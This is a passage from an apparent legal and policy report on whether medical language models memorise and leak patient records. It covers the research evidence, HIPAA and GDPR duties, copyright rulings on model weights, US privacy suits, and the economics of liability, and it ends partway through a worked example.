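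Fine-tuning also made the model more useful. Its first suggestion was correct for 54.8% of patients, up from 48.6%. In a related model, accuracy peaked after seven passes through the records, but copying had already increased substantially by the third or fourth. A vendor that stops training when accuracy peaks will therefore still have a model that has memorised records.

Most of these experiments used English, while a European vendor may sell the same product in several languages. Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025), in *The Model's Language Matters*, fine-tuned one small text-writing model per language on 10,000 medical sentences. Given five words of a sentence, the English model reproduced fewer than 1,000 distinct passages and the French one about 1,200, compared with more than 6,000 for Spanish and 8,000 for Italian. They attribute the differences to the structure of the languages, but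 each language had a different base model, which could also explain them. The sentences were translated medical text rather than patients' records. In their membership inference test, by contrast, English was the most exposed. A vendor should not assume that a test in English also covers its Italian product, though the results don't show which language is safest.

### What the attacker already knows

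A leak tells someone little if they need most of a record to get the rest out of the model. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), a group led from MIT, built the tests in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* around this idea. They used a model trained on sequences of codes for diagnoses, drugs and laboratory tests instead of text. They took a patient's record, removed any code that directly indicated a sensitive condition, gave the model part of what remained and had it continue the record many times. They flagged the patient when the sensitive condition appeared in more than 30% of the continuations.

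Given only a patient's age or similar details, the model flagged nobody. Given the first 50 codes of each record, it flagged 202 patients for mental illness, and 72% of those flags were correct. But a correct prediction doesn't necessarily mean the model memorized the patient's record. It predicted HIV for one patient with a very low count of a type of immune cell, and a doctor might have suspected HIV from that too. It also predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old whose record showed little more than some falls.

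Tonekaboni's team tried to separate memory from inference by changing the patient's age and checking whether the prediction stayed the same. In the examples they describe, the prediction mostly held for people of similar ages, which suggests the model was using a general pattern. The test is imperfect because age is medical evidence, so a prediction may change for good clinical reasons.

Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, used a better control. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 378,035 identifiable notes from 26,948 patients of small family practices in the United States. They then compared its performance on these patients with its performance on patients outside the training data who were similar in age, sex and number of notes. Better performance on the training patients was likely due to memorisation.

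| What the attacker knows | AUC for abortion | AUC for HIV | Average gain from being in the training data, six diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, family status and job | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.000 |
| The same, plus the name | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.020 |
| The same, plus some medicines | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.024 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and practice | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.223 |

The details in the last row contain no medical information, and most of them appear on an appointment reminder that a relative might see. When the model was given those details, 96% of the notes it generated contained at least one passage copied from the patient's own notes, and these generated notes drew on an average of 2.8 different visits. So the argument that an attacker must already know most of the record fails for this model.

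The accuracy of disclosures about individual diagnoses depends on how common the diagnosis is among the patients tested. When the model disclosed an abortion, it was right 98% of the time, but about half of the patients in that test had had one. If the rate were about 8%, as in the training data, a model with the same error rates would be right roughly 80% of the time. Some of the copied text was also harmless, with 36% of the copied tokens coming from templates such as lists of normal findings.

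Ronaghi's team trained only on patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, left their names in, and tested the model before any chat training. They present the results as proof that such leaks can happen, not as an estimate of how often they do. For a hospital, though, the most worrying detail is the form of the prompt, because an assistant that drafts letters ordinarily receives the patient's name, date of birth, visit date and doctor. If that patient's old notes were in the training data, an honest request could bring up an abortion from years ago that is irrelevant to a letter about a broken wrist. The experiment did not measure how often such a prompt brings up a different patient's details, as happened in the hypothetical draft.

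### Why removing names is not enough

Suppose a hospital serves 300,000 people and a disease affects one person in 50,000. About six people in the area have it, perhaps three of them women, and probably only one of those is in her thirties. If a model leaks a letter that mentions the disease and the patient's sex and age, a neighbour who knows she is ill can recognise her and learn whatever else the letter contains. A letter about high blood pressure that gave the same sex and age would fit thousands of people.

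In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much identifying information remains in cleaned notes. They took 222,949 notes from a New York hospital, removed the identifiers with standard software and trained a small model to predict six facts about each patient, including sex, borough and type of insurance. The model predicted sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time. For borough, its AUC was 0.78 on the cleaned notes and 0.83 on the originals, so cleaning removed little information about where patients lived. Even predicting borough from the diagnosis alone gave an AUC of 0.59.

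Researchers used the predicted facts about each patient to search a database, then picked one of the matching people at random. At best, this found the right person 0.34% of the time, about 37 times as often as the best result from guessing the most common values. The attack requires a database of all the hospital's patients, which most attackers lack. But 0.34% is an average, and someone with a rare disease runs a much higher risk than someone with a common one.

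Evidence from language models that rare diagnoses lead to leaks is weaker. Tonekaboni's team gave their model a patient's age and a diagnosis code that appeared only once in the training data. Two codes produced worrying predictions, but they were for sedative dependence and a manic episode, so the codes already indicated the sensitive condition. The stronger reason for caution is that a rare diagnosis identifies the patient once leaked, whether or not it is more likely to leak.

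Cleaning software also misses some private information. The Yale researchers checked 200 outputs by hand and found 30 identifiers that their detection tool had missed, although 23 of these were only the patient's sex. They found another 98 sensitive details that fall outside the standard categories, such as substance abuse, a relative's role in the patient's care or an unusual treatment. A hospital can protect patients with rare illnesses better by leaving their letters out of the shared notes than by relying on the removal of names.

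### HIPAA and its two routes to de-identification

The main US federal law on medical privacy is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). It binds covered entities, which are health insurers, billing clearinghouses and healthcare providers that bill electronically, and their business associates, which are companies that handle patient data for them. The data it protects are called protected health information. A developer that scrapes a fundraising page is neither a covered entity nor a business associate, so variant A falls outside HIPAA. A vendor that receives a hospital's identifiable notes to provide it with a service is a business associate. It generally can't use those notes to train a product for other customers without the patients' authorisation, so vendors have good reason to want de-identified notes.

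HIPAA offers two ways to de-identify data. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 types of identifier, including names, record numbers and all dates more precise than the year. It must also not actually know that someone could use the remaining data to identify a patient. Under Expert Determination, a qualified expert finds that the risk of identification is very small and, as JD Supra notes, documents the methods and results. HIPAA sets no numerical threshold for "very small", and the EDPB sets none for "insignificant".

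Diagnoses are not on the list of 18 identifiers, however rare they are. The condition about actual knowledge gives patients a little protection. According to a summary on Mondaq, the government's guidance gives the example of a patient described in the record as a former president of a state university. By the same reasoning, a hospital that knows it has treated the only local case of a disease should not rely on Safe Harbor for that letter. But HHS's *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012), from the department that enforces HIPAA, says that knowing about re-identification studies is not enough to count as actual knowledge. A hospital could therefore read Jiang's results and keep using Safe Harbor.

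According to the TMA Privacy Office (2014), a privacy office in the US military's health system, compliance obligations under the HIPAA Privacy Rule are "eliminated" once the information is properly de-identified. If a model memorises de-identified medical notes, the consequences depend on why the patient became identifiable.

If the cleaning software missed a name, the notes were strictly never de-identified, so HIPAA applied to them all along and the hospital may have committed a breach when it sent them to the vendor. If the hospital removed everything on the list but a neighbour recognised the patient from a rare illness, HIPAA probably requires nobody to act. The information was not protected when the hospital released it, and HIPAA does not prohibit outsiders from identifying patients, though some state laws do, including California's. The data become protected again only if a covered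 entity or its business associate re-identifies them.

Hospitals can prepare for a leak by attaching a code to each de-identified record that lets them find the patient again. HIPAA allows covered entities to do this as long as the code is not derived from information about the person, according to Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*. If a model leaks a letter, the hospital can search its de-identified notes for the passage and use the code to find the patient.

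### Who must notify a breach under HIPAA

HIPAA presumes that an impermissible use or disclosure of protected health information is a breach unless the organisation can show a low probability that someone compromised the data. The assessment covers what the information was, who received it, whether they actually saw it and what the organisation did to reduce the risk. A business associate must tell the covered entity, and the covered entity must tell the patient. Each must do so without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach.

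If the vendor is an independent contractor, the hospital's 60 days usually start only when it hears from the vendor, so the patient might wait up to 120 days. For breaches affecting fewer than 500 people, the hospital has until 60 days after the end of the calendar year to tell the government. A hospital that discovers a single leaked name in January could therefore report it about 14 months later.

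### Dinerstein v. Google

Patients who object to the sharing itself have had little success in court. The University of Chicago Medical Center gave Google several years of patient records to train software to predict patients' healthcare needs. The parties described the records as de-identified, though the records still contained dates. Their contract banned Google from trying to identify anyone. Matt Dinerstein, a former patient, sued both organisations on behalf of a class. According to Justia's *Dinerstein v. Google, LLC* (2023), his claims included breach of contract, consumer fraud and invasion of privacy.

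He argued that the records were insufficiently de-identified. But as the law firm Wiley pointed out in *The Risks of De-Identified Health Data Sharing*, he did not allege that anyone had identified him or that he had suffered tangible harm. The trial court dismissed the case in 2020, mainly because the law did not support his claims. In July 2023 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal, holding instead that he lacked standing, which in federal court requires an injury that is concrete, actual or imminent, and traceable to the defendant. The court therefore did not decide whether the hospital had broken its promises to patients.

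Memorisation could change part of that reasoning, because a patient whose name and diagnosis appear in a stranger's letter can point to a disclosure, whereas Dinerstein could point only to what Google might do with the records. A patient who merely suspects that a model has memorised their record is in much the same position as Dinerstein. Even extracting the record in a test might not be enough if only the researcher saw the result. HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, so they would need to rely on state law.

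### Health data in the EU

Article 9 of the GDPR bans processing health data, with listed exceptions. A hospital drafting a discharge letter can use the exception for providing healthcare, which requires professional secrecy. That exception fits poorly when a vendor trains a commercial product on patients' notes, since the training is not part of those patients' care. The vendor would more plausibly rely on explicit consent or on the exception for scientific research, which needs a basis in EU or national law and safeguards for patients. Each member state can add conditions for health data, so a hospital may be allowed to share notes in one country but not in another.

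The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, will offer another route. Most of its rules on secondary use, meaning use for purposes other than treating the patient, are due to apply from March 2029. Hospitals and other data holders will have to make health data available to applicants who obtain a permit from a public health data access body. Permitted purposes include research and training AI systems. The regulation forbids using the data to set insurance terms, advertise or make other decisions that harm people. Patients can opt out of secondary use. Applicants normally receive anonymised data, or coded data if they can justify the need.

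The permit holder works on the data inside a secure computing environment and may take out only non-personal data. This could become the EU's strongest rule against memorised patient records. If the EDPB is right that a model likely to give out patients' details is not anonymous, the vendor may not remove such a model from the environment. The access body would have both the notes and the trained model in the same place, which no public authority has today, so it could test the model for memorised notes before any hospital used the assistant.

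It is uncertain whether access bodies will run such tests, because the regulation was written mainly with tables and statistics in mind and does not prescribe a memorisation test. Vendors may also avoid the scheme by making private agreements with hospitals. The GDPR would still govern those agreements. A hospital that owns its vendor, as in Hamburg, would have little reason to apply for a permit.

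### Variant B under both systems

Suppose one hospital supplied the notes, the vendor trained on them, and the stranger's name appeared in a draft at a second hospital. The table assumes the vendor trained on the notes for its own product.

| Party | Under HIPAA | Under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital that supplied the notes | Must de-identify them or get patients' authorisation; must notify the patient within 60 days of learning of a breach | Needs an Article 9 exception to share the notes, even coded ones |
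| Vendor | Must tell the supplying hospital within 60 days if it is a business associate | Must notify its authority within 72 hours unless a risk is unlikely, and repair the model |
| Hospital where the draft appeared | Probably must notify the patient if it passed the letter to an outsider | Must notify its authority within 72 hours unless a risk is unlikely |

Under both American law and the GDPR, the hospital that supplies the notes must act first, before any leak. Under American law, it has no further duties once it has properly de-identified the notes. This encourages hospitals to de-identify their notes but gives them no reason to check later whether a model has memorised what remains. Under the GDPR, coded notes normally remain personal data for the hospital that holds the key, so it must choose its vendor carefully and its duties continue after it shares the notes.

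After a leak, the GDPR's reporting deadline falls first on the hospital where the doctor noticed the name, which knows least about where the name came from. Under HIPAA, the duty to tell the patient falls mainly on the hospital that supplied the notes, but it may not know about the leak until the vendor reports it. Neither law requires the hospital that found the leak to tell the hospital that supplied the notes, although the supplying hospital could identify the patient from its own files within minutes.

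## Who pays when a case goes to court

Fines under the GDPR and the AI Act go to public funds, so a patient who wants compensation for a leak has to sue. The type of claim largely determines which company has to answer it and how much the patient must prove about how the leak happened.

| Claim | Whom the patient can sue | What the patient must prove | Does a leak alone count as damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
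| GDPR, Article 82 | Any controller or processor involved | A breach of the GDPR, damage, and a causal link | Often, since worry or loss of control can be enough |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The vendor, and the developer as maker of a component | A defect, damage of a listed kind, and a causal link | No |
| National law on confidentiality and personality rights | Usually the hospital | Varies, but often fault and a serious intrusion | Sometimes |
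| US state law | Usually the hospital or vendor | Varies, but often that an outsider saw the data | In a few states |

### Compensation under the GDPR

Article 82 gives anyone who suffers damage from a breach of the GDPR a right to compensation, whether or not the damage is financial. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the EU Court of Justice held that the claimant must prove a breach, actual damage and a causal link between them, but that the damage need not be serious.

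The hospital is the easiest to sue because it is the controller of the draft letter, and the letter itself proves the disclosure. The patient doesn't have to explain how the name got there, because the Court held in another 2023 case, about hackers who broke into Bulgaria's tax agency, that the controller must prove its security was appropriate. Suing the vendor or the developer is much harder because the patient would have to show that the company took part in the processing that caused the harm, which usually means tracing the name to the clinical notes or the web data. A vendor that acted only as a processor is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors or departed from the controller's lawful instructions.

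When several controllers or processors take part in the same processing and share responsibility for the damage, Article 82(4) makes each liable for all of it. Whoever pays then has a right of recourse to recover the others' shares. Suppose a court orders the hospital to pay €2,000, and a later court finds the vendor 80% responsible because it left the name in its notes. The hospital gets €1,600 back. If the vendor has gone bankrupt, the hospital bears the full €2,000. The patient doesn't have to prove how responsibility is divided, but to recover its money the hospital must prove the vendor's share with evidence that the vendor holds.

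Much depends on the words "the same processing". If the assistant runs on the developer's servers, the developer, the vendor and the hospital all take part in producing the draft. If the vendor downloaded the weights, the developer took no part in drafting. It collected the web page and trained the model long before, and a court following *Fashion ID* might treat that as separate processing. The patient would then have to bring a separate case against the developer or rely on national rules for cases where several parties cause the same damage.

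A company escapes liability if it proves that it is "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. The Court of Justice reads Article 82 as liability for fault, which judges presume unless the company disproves it. The Court held in 2024, in a case about unwanted advertising, that a company can't defend itself by blaming an employee. A hospital might succeed by proving that it had investigated the vendor, compared the names in every draft with the patient's file, and had a doctor read each letter. It has little chance if it sent the letters out unread. In variant A, where the name came from the public web, the vendor may also have a defence if it tested the assistant properly. The developer chose to collect the page, so its main argument would be that the training was lawful.

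That argument succeeded in 2025, when the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on users' public posts. The court found that the balance of interests favoured Meta and that the stricter rules for special category data did not prevent the training. Hacker (2026), in *AI in EU Law*, calls the judgment "spectacularly misguided" on the second point, because the judges inferred from the AI Act's silence that it restricts those rules. The criticism is convincing, since the AI Act leaves the GDPR untouched. The court ruled in summary proceedings and only on one company's plans, but if other courts follow it, a patient in variant A could struggle to show that the developer broke the GDPR.

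### What a leak is worth

The Court of Justice accepts many kinds of harm but requires proof. A well-founded fear of misuse can count. Annoyance can also count, as the Court held in 2025 after a bank sent a message about a job applicant's salary to the wrong person. A purely hypothetical risk does not. In a 2024 case, staff at a German electronics shop gave a customer's contract papers, with income and bank details, to another customer and got them back within about half an hour. The Court held that fear of misuse is not damage if the other person demonstrably never read the papers. A claim would therefore be weak if only the doctor saw the name and then deleted it, and much stronger if another patient took the letter home and read it.

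In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a large leak in which strangers had collected Facebook users' details, including phone numbers, and published them online. It held that losing control of one's data is damage in itself, even without proof of misuse or particular fear, and indicated that about €100 would be reasonable compensation. In 2025 the Federal Labour Court awarded €200 to an employee whose employer had passed on more data than agreed for a trial of personnel software. Awards for health data have been higher. In 2021 the Higher Regional Court of Düsseldorf awarded €2,000 to a person whose health insurer had emailed their medical file to the wrong address.

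Sums like these don't cover the cost of an investigation. At four cents an hour, the roughly 65,000 processor-hours that went into Barmina and colleagues' search index would cost about €2,600, more than the Düsseldorf award. Individual patients will therefore tend to sue the hospital rather than the developer, even in variant A, where the developer had the best chance of keeping the data out.

A patient may also learn from a researcher's test that a model has memorised their letter, even though no user has seen it. Under the German ruling, the patient could argue that they have already lost control of the letter. The company would reply that the risk is hypothetical. The patient's argument seems stronger when the weights are public, because nobody can recall the copies. It seems weaker for a hosted model, because the owner can still block the passage or replace the model.

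### The Product Liability Directive

An EU directive adopted in 2024 makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, whether the program runs on the customer's machine or in the cloud. The 1985 directive it replaces left doubt about whether software is a product. The new rules apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. An assistant sold before then stays under the old rules unless a later substantial modification makes it a new product.

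In the hospital case, the vendor is the manufacturer of the assistant, and the developer is the manufacturer of a component. If a defect in the model makes the assistant defective, the injured person can sue either of them for the whole damage. This would cover a developer whose weights the vendor downloaded, which Article 82 of the GDPR may not. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, and lawyers will argue about whether a large company's free release qualifies. Even if it does, the vendor stays liable for whatever it builds into its product. The hospital is liable only if it made the assistant itself or substantially modified it.

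The rules on evidence would help a patient whose only evidence is a printed letter. Once the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Judges can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

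An ordinary leak falls outside the directive, which covers only death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim did not use professionally. The recitals distinguish corruption from data leaks and add that privacy infringements do not by themselves trigger liability. Personal injury does include medically recognised harm to mental health, so a patient who develops depression after the letter reveals a diagnosis to an employer could claim for the depression, but one who is only embarrassed could not.

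The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to prove fault-based claims against AI companies. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, so for most leaks the patient has to rely on Article 82 and national law.

### Copyright judgments on what the weights contain

Courts have so far examined regurgitation almost entirely in copyright cases. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, and on 11 November 2025 the Regional Court in Munich largely ruled for GEMA. *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports that the judges were convinced that two of ChatGPT's models, 4 and 4o, contained the lyrics, because the lyrics could be retrieved from them. The judges considered it irrelevant that the parameters hold probabilities and not a plain copy.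 The court ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany and held it liable for damages, without yet setting the amount. Thyagarajan's *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* reports that the court considered OpenAI negligent because the risk of memorisation had been known since 2021. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, and the case is before the Munich Higher Regional Court.

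The same chamber went further on 31 July 2026 in GEMA's case against Suno, a US company whose software generates songs from text prompts. Conventus Law, a legal publisher, describes how the court decided that six songs were in the model. GEMA's prompts gave lyrics, a title and a style but nothing about the melody, and GEMA repeated each prompt between 4 and 176 times. The outputs still reproduced the melodies. The same words can be set to different music, so the melodies could not have come from the prompts, and the judges thought the match too close for chance. One matching output per song was enough. The judges refused to appoint an expert because Suno had neither engaged with the research in evidence nor offered another explanation. Suno can appeal.

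A patient could use most of this reasoning. A doctor who asks for a discharge letter does not mention the stranger whose name appears in it. If the name was not in the full prompt either, it came from the parameters or from chance, and repeating the same request does not steer the model towards that name. Chance is harder to rule out here than with a famous melody, which a model will not compose by accident, because a model can invent an ordinary name and diagnosis. The Munich approach would therefore mainly help a patient with a rare name or illness, and a company that offered the court no other explanation might lose.

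London's High Court reached the opposite result on weights a week before the first Munich judgment. Getty Images, the photo agency, sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains that Getty accepted by the time of trial that there was no evidence of training in the UK, and abandoned its claims about training and outputs. The remaining copyright issue was whether the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported or dealt in. The judge held that an intangible thing such as a model could be an infringing copy, but that this model wasn't, because its weights had never stored the pictures. According to Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty's UK showdown with Stability AI* (2025), the weights had only learned patterns and features.

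In December 2025 Getty got permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", according to Tobitt (2025) in Press Gazette. Tobitt reports that a judge said the issue had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". Getty argues that the term does not require an actual copy. According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, published in November 2026, the Court of Appeal hearing was in the same week.

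The two courts may disagree less than their results suggest. Mondaq's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright* points out that they had very different evidence about how prompts could make a model reproduce training works, and that the two countries define reproduction differently. GEMA had evidence that simple prompts repeatedly returned the lyrics. A model can memorise some items and not others, so a court can't use a finding about nine songs to decide whether Getty's photographs, or a particular patient's letter, were memorised.

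American courts have not yet ruled on when a model contains a copy of a work. Lemley and Cooper expect them to take a functional approach, under which it does only if the work is straightforward to extract. They find this unsatisfying as policy but think it is the most likely result under current law. They add that if the weights contain a copy, a deployer that downloads them makes another copy and infringes directly, even if the model never outputs the work.

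The functional approach works poorly for personal data. A name that rarely appears in drafts is hard to extract on purpose, but an assistant that many hospitals use would still leak it regularly. Revealing a diagnosis once can do all the harm, whereas a novelist loses little when one user sees one sentence. The EDPB's test is better because it also counts data that users come across by accident. Getty's case is the least applicable, because the High Court was interpreting the words "infringing copy" in a British statute, while data protection law depends on whether someone can learn about a person, whatever form the information takes.

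Courts could agree that model weights contain both copyrighted works and personal data and still order different remedies for each. Hacker considers it nearly infeasible to remove either from the weights, but proposes that people should generally be able to stop the use of their personal data, with specific exceptions, while developers should be free to use copyrighted works if they pay according to what the model outputs. The distinction makes sense for medical records. A royalty gives a songwriter most of what copyright law is meant to secure, but paying a patient for each leak would not be an adequate remedy.

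### Who answers for an output

Both Munich defendants blamed the user who typed the prompt. In the OpenAI case, the court held that simple prompts do not shift responsibility to the user. In the Suno case, according to Conventus Law, the court reasoned that Suno had decisive influence over the songs because it chose the training data and the design and ran the service, while users only started the process with open-ended prompts. For the same reason, Suno could not use the EU rule that protects companies that host other people's content. The result might be different for a user who steers the model towards a particular work.

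Like the user whom the Munich court excused, the doctor in the hospital case did not steer the model. But OpenAI and Suno each trained their own model and ran the service, so the court never had to divide the responsibility. If responsibility depends on who chose the training data, the developer would be responsible for a leaked web page and the vendor for leaked clinical notes. If it depends on who runs the service, the host would be responsible for both. The hospital's resemblance to the user would not excuse it under the GDPR, which makes it a controller however little it influenced the text.

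One claim in the OpenAI case concerned people rather than works. GEMA argued that ChatGPT had infringed songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them, but the court dismissed the claim. MME (2026), a Swiss law firm, explains that the alterations did not seriously infringe the writers' social sphere, meaning their professional and public activities. A diagnosis belongs to the private sphere, which German law protects more strongly, so the dismissal is weak evidence of how a court would rule on a leaked medical record.

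The EU Court of Justice now has its first case on generative AI. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google because its chatbot Gemini had used the publisher's articles in answers. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave the Court a non-binding opinion, which focused on answers that Gemini writes from articles it has retrieved from the web. According to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he considers a provider responsible for infringing outputs if they are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken suitable measures to counter them credibly and effectively.

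That test would work well for leaks because it depends on what the company did to prevent them, so nobody has to settle what the weights contain. Its subject is closest to variant C, where the assistant fetches the wrong patient's file. Another part of the opinion does not suit leaks. Szpunar would let publishers protect the wording of their articles but leave the facts free for anyone to use. A patient's name and illness are facts, so a chatbot could reword a leaked letter, avoid any copyright claim and still disclose both.

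Szpunar considered the Hungarian court's questions about training hypothetical, since nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on these articles. He still thought that EU copyright law generally permits training on protected works under its exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. He warns in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that some of his views on such questions are provisional. The Munich court reads the exception more narrowly. It held in the Suno case that the exception does not cover works that end up in a model's parameters, and that training on protected works falls outside it altogether if nobody can prevent memorisation. A developer would struggle to meet that condition, because no one can promise to prevent memorisation completely. Google's own lawyer conceded at the hearing in the Google case that statistical systems cannot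 entirely rule it out, according to Hong of Courthouse News.

In December 2025 the Court of Justice held that a Romanian online marketplace was a controller of the personal data in a user's advertisement and should have identified sensitive advertisements before publishing them. The advertisement falsely offered a woman's sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. The court is unlikely to be more lenient with a company whose own software writes the text.

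*New York Times v. Microsoft and OpenAI*, in federal court in Manhattan, is the only one of these cases that names both a developer and another company that deploys its models. Microsoft built OpenAI's models into its Bing search engine and Copilot assistant. In 2025 the judge allowed the main claims to proceed, including that both companies contributed to copyright infringement by their users. The publishers have since asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a full trial, and OpenAI opposed the request in October 2026. A judgment could show how much a company that deploys someone else's model must know before it becomes liable. It would apply only partly to privacy cases, because much of the dispute concerns fair use, an American defence that permits some unlicensed copying and has no counterpart in privacy law.

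| Case | Do the weights contain copies? | Who answers for outputs? | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMA v OpenAI | Yes, of the nine lyrics | OpenAI | On appeal in Munich |
| GEMA v Suno | Yes, of the six songs | Suno | Not final |
| Getty v Stability AI | No | Getty dropped the claim | At the Court of Appeal |
| Like Company v Google | Not at issue in the main dispute | The provider, on certain conditions, in the adviser's view | Awaiting judgment |
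| New York Times v Microsoft and OpenAI | No ruling | No ruling | Summary judgment stage |

### Privacy suits in the United States

No known lawsuit in any country is yet based on a proven leak of memorised personal data. American privacy suits against AI developers mostly challenge how the companies collected data, and many have ended early.

The first lawsuits came in 2023, when plaintiffs in California filed proposed class actions against OpenAI and Microsoft, and against Google, for scraping personal information from the web. The plaintiffs withdrew one of the OpenAI cases. A judge dismissed a similar one in May 2024, objecting to its length and its many complaints about AI in general. The following month, another judge dismissed the Google complaint for being too long, and the plaintiffs continued with only copyright claims. In January 2025, a LinkedIn customer sued the company, alleging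 that it had trained AI on private messages, but dropped the suit within days after LinkedIn showed the customer's lawyers evidence that it had not.

Newer suits follow the same pattern. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs* reports a proposed class action in a California federal court that accuses OpenAI of taking sensitive data from millions of young users without valid consent and training models on it. Because the alleged wrong is taking the data, the plaintiffs can describe it without knowing whether any model has repeated what a child typed.

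Standing is the main obstacle in federal court. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and criminals. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to outside businesses could sue for damages, because the false label on the others had stayed in the agency's files. By that logic, a person whose diagnosis is in a model's parameters cannot sue for damages until somebody receives it.

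Judges have applied similar reasoning in suits against AI companies. In 2024 a New York judge dismissed a suit by the news sites Raw Story and AlterNet against OpenAI for lack of standing. The judge thought it unlikely that ChatGPT would reproduce one of their articles, given how much text it was trained on. Programmers who sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over a coding assistant met the same objection in 2023, when the judge found that they had not shown that the assistant had output their own code, or identified any private information that it had disclosed. Some of them later produced examples of copied code, and the judge then accepted that they had standing to seek damages. A patient who could produce the leaked letter would likewise have a stronger case for standing.

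The patient would still have to fit the facts into a legal claim, which would be difficult. The tort of publicising private facts generally requires disclosure to the public at large, so a letter sent to one wrong person would not usually qualify. In variant A, the relative's fundraising page had already made the illness public. Intrusion into someone's private affairs has to be intentional, and a leak is accidental. A negligence claim usually requires a financial loss or some other recognised injury. A developer might also invoke Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for content that others provide, although it is doubtful that this covers text written by the company's own model.

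California has come closest to dealing with models directly. A 2024 amendment to its consumer privacy act, in force since January 2025, states that personal information can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". This partly matches the EDPB's position and supports people who ask a company to disclose or delete what its model holds about them. It adds little to a claim for money, because individuals can sue under the act only over certain security breaches, for roughly $100 to $800 each. Those claims use a separate, narrower definition of personal information, which the amendment did not change. The act also excludes much publicly available information, probably including the fundraising page.

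In variant B, where the name came from the vendor's clinical notes, an older Californian law, the Confidentiality of Medical Information Act, offers more. It lets patients claim $1,000, without proving any loss, from a healthcare provider that negligently releases their medical information, and it also covers some companies that hold patients' records. California's courts are not bound by the federal rules on standing, but they require that an unauthorised person actually viewed the information. A letter that another patient took home and read would meet this requirement. The patient would still have to prove that the hospital or the vendor had been negligent.

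## How liability rules and contracts change what each party does

Companies that expect to pay damages to patients after a leak have a reason to prevent one. The strength of this incentive depends on who has to pay, how often anyone can prove the cause, and what the companies have agreed among themselves. Economists have studied these questions for road accidents, pollution and faulty products, and most of their results carry over to leaks.

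### Who should pay for prevention

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the law should place the cost of an accident on the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented it most cheaply. A court applying the usual test of negligence asks whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972) proposes that the court instead ask which party was better placed to make that comparison and act on it. That party is the vendor when the model leaks a name from the fine-tuning notes, the developer when it leaks personal data from a scraped web page, and the hospital and its vendor when the system discloses a file it should not have retrieved.

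The idea works best when one party can prevent the accident alone. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, points out that it assumes exactly this. Leaks rarely fit the assumption, because neither the developer's measures nor the hospital's catch every leak. The law then has to get the right amount of care from each. If the developer spends x on prevention, the deployer spends y, the chance of a leak is p(x, y) and the harm is h, the best result is the pair of x and y that makes this sum as small as possible:

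x + y + p(x, y) × h

Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than a court requires. Shavell shows that when only one party can affect the risk, either rule can lead it to take the right amount of care. A strictly liable company bears both the cost of care and the expected harm, so it keeps the total low. Under negligence, meeting the standard is cheaper for the company than paying for harm.

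Under strict liability, a court needs to establish the harm and its cause, while under negligence it must also decide how much care the company should have taken and how much it took. If the court cannot observe some part of that care, such as how closely staff read samples of the cleaned notes, it cannot include that part in the standard, and the company has no reason to do it well. A strictly liable company still has a reason, because it pays for the leaks that result.

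The rules also differ in how much of a risky activity they allow. Suppose a developer has taken every precaution a court could require, and leaks still cause 5,000 of expected harm per hospital each year. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing for those leaks, so it leaves their cost out of the price, and a hospital that gains only 4,000 a year from the assistant will buy it. Under strict liability, the developer adds the 5,000 to the price and the hospital does not buy. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, makes the same point with taxis. If careful drivers never paid for the pedestrians they hit, fares would be too low and there would be too many journeys.

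### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A developer serves 100 deployers, each with a 2% annual chance of a leak that would cost 1,000,000. The developer can cut each deployer's chance to 0.5% by spending 200,000 in total. Each deployer can cut its own chance to 1% by spending 5,000. If the developer and the deployers all act, each deployer's chance falls to 0.25%.

| Who takes measures | Cost of the measures | Expected leaks a year | Expected harm | Total |
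|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 2 | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
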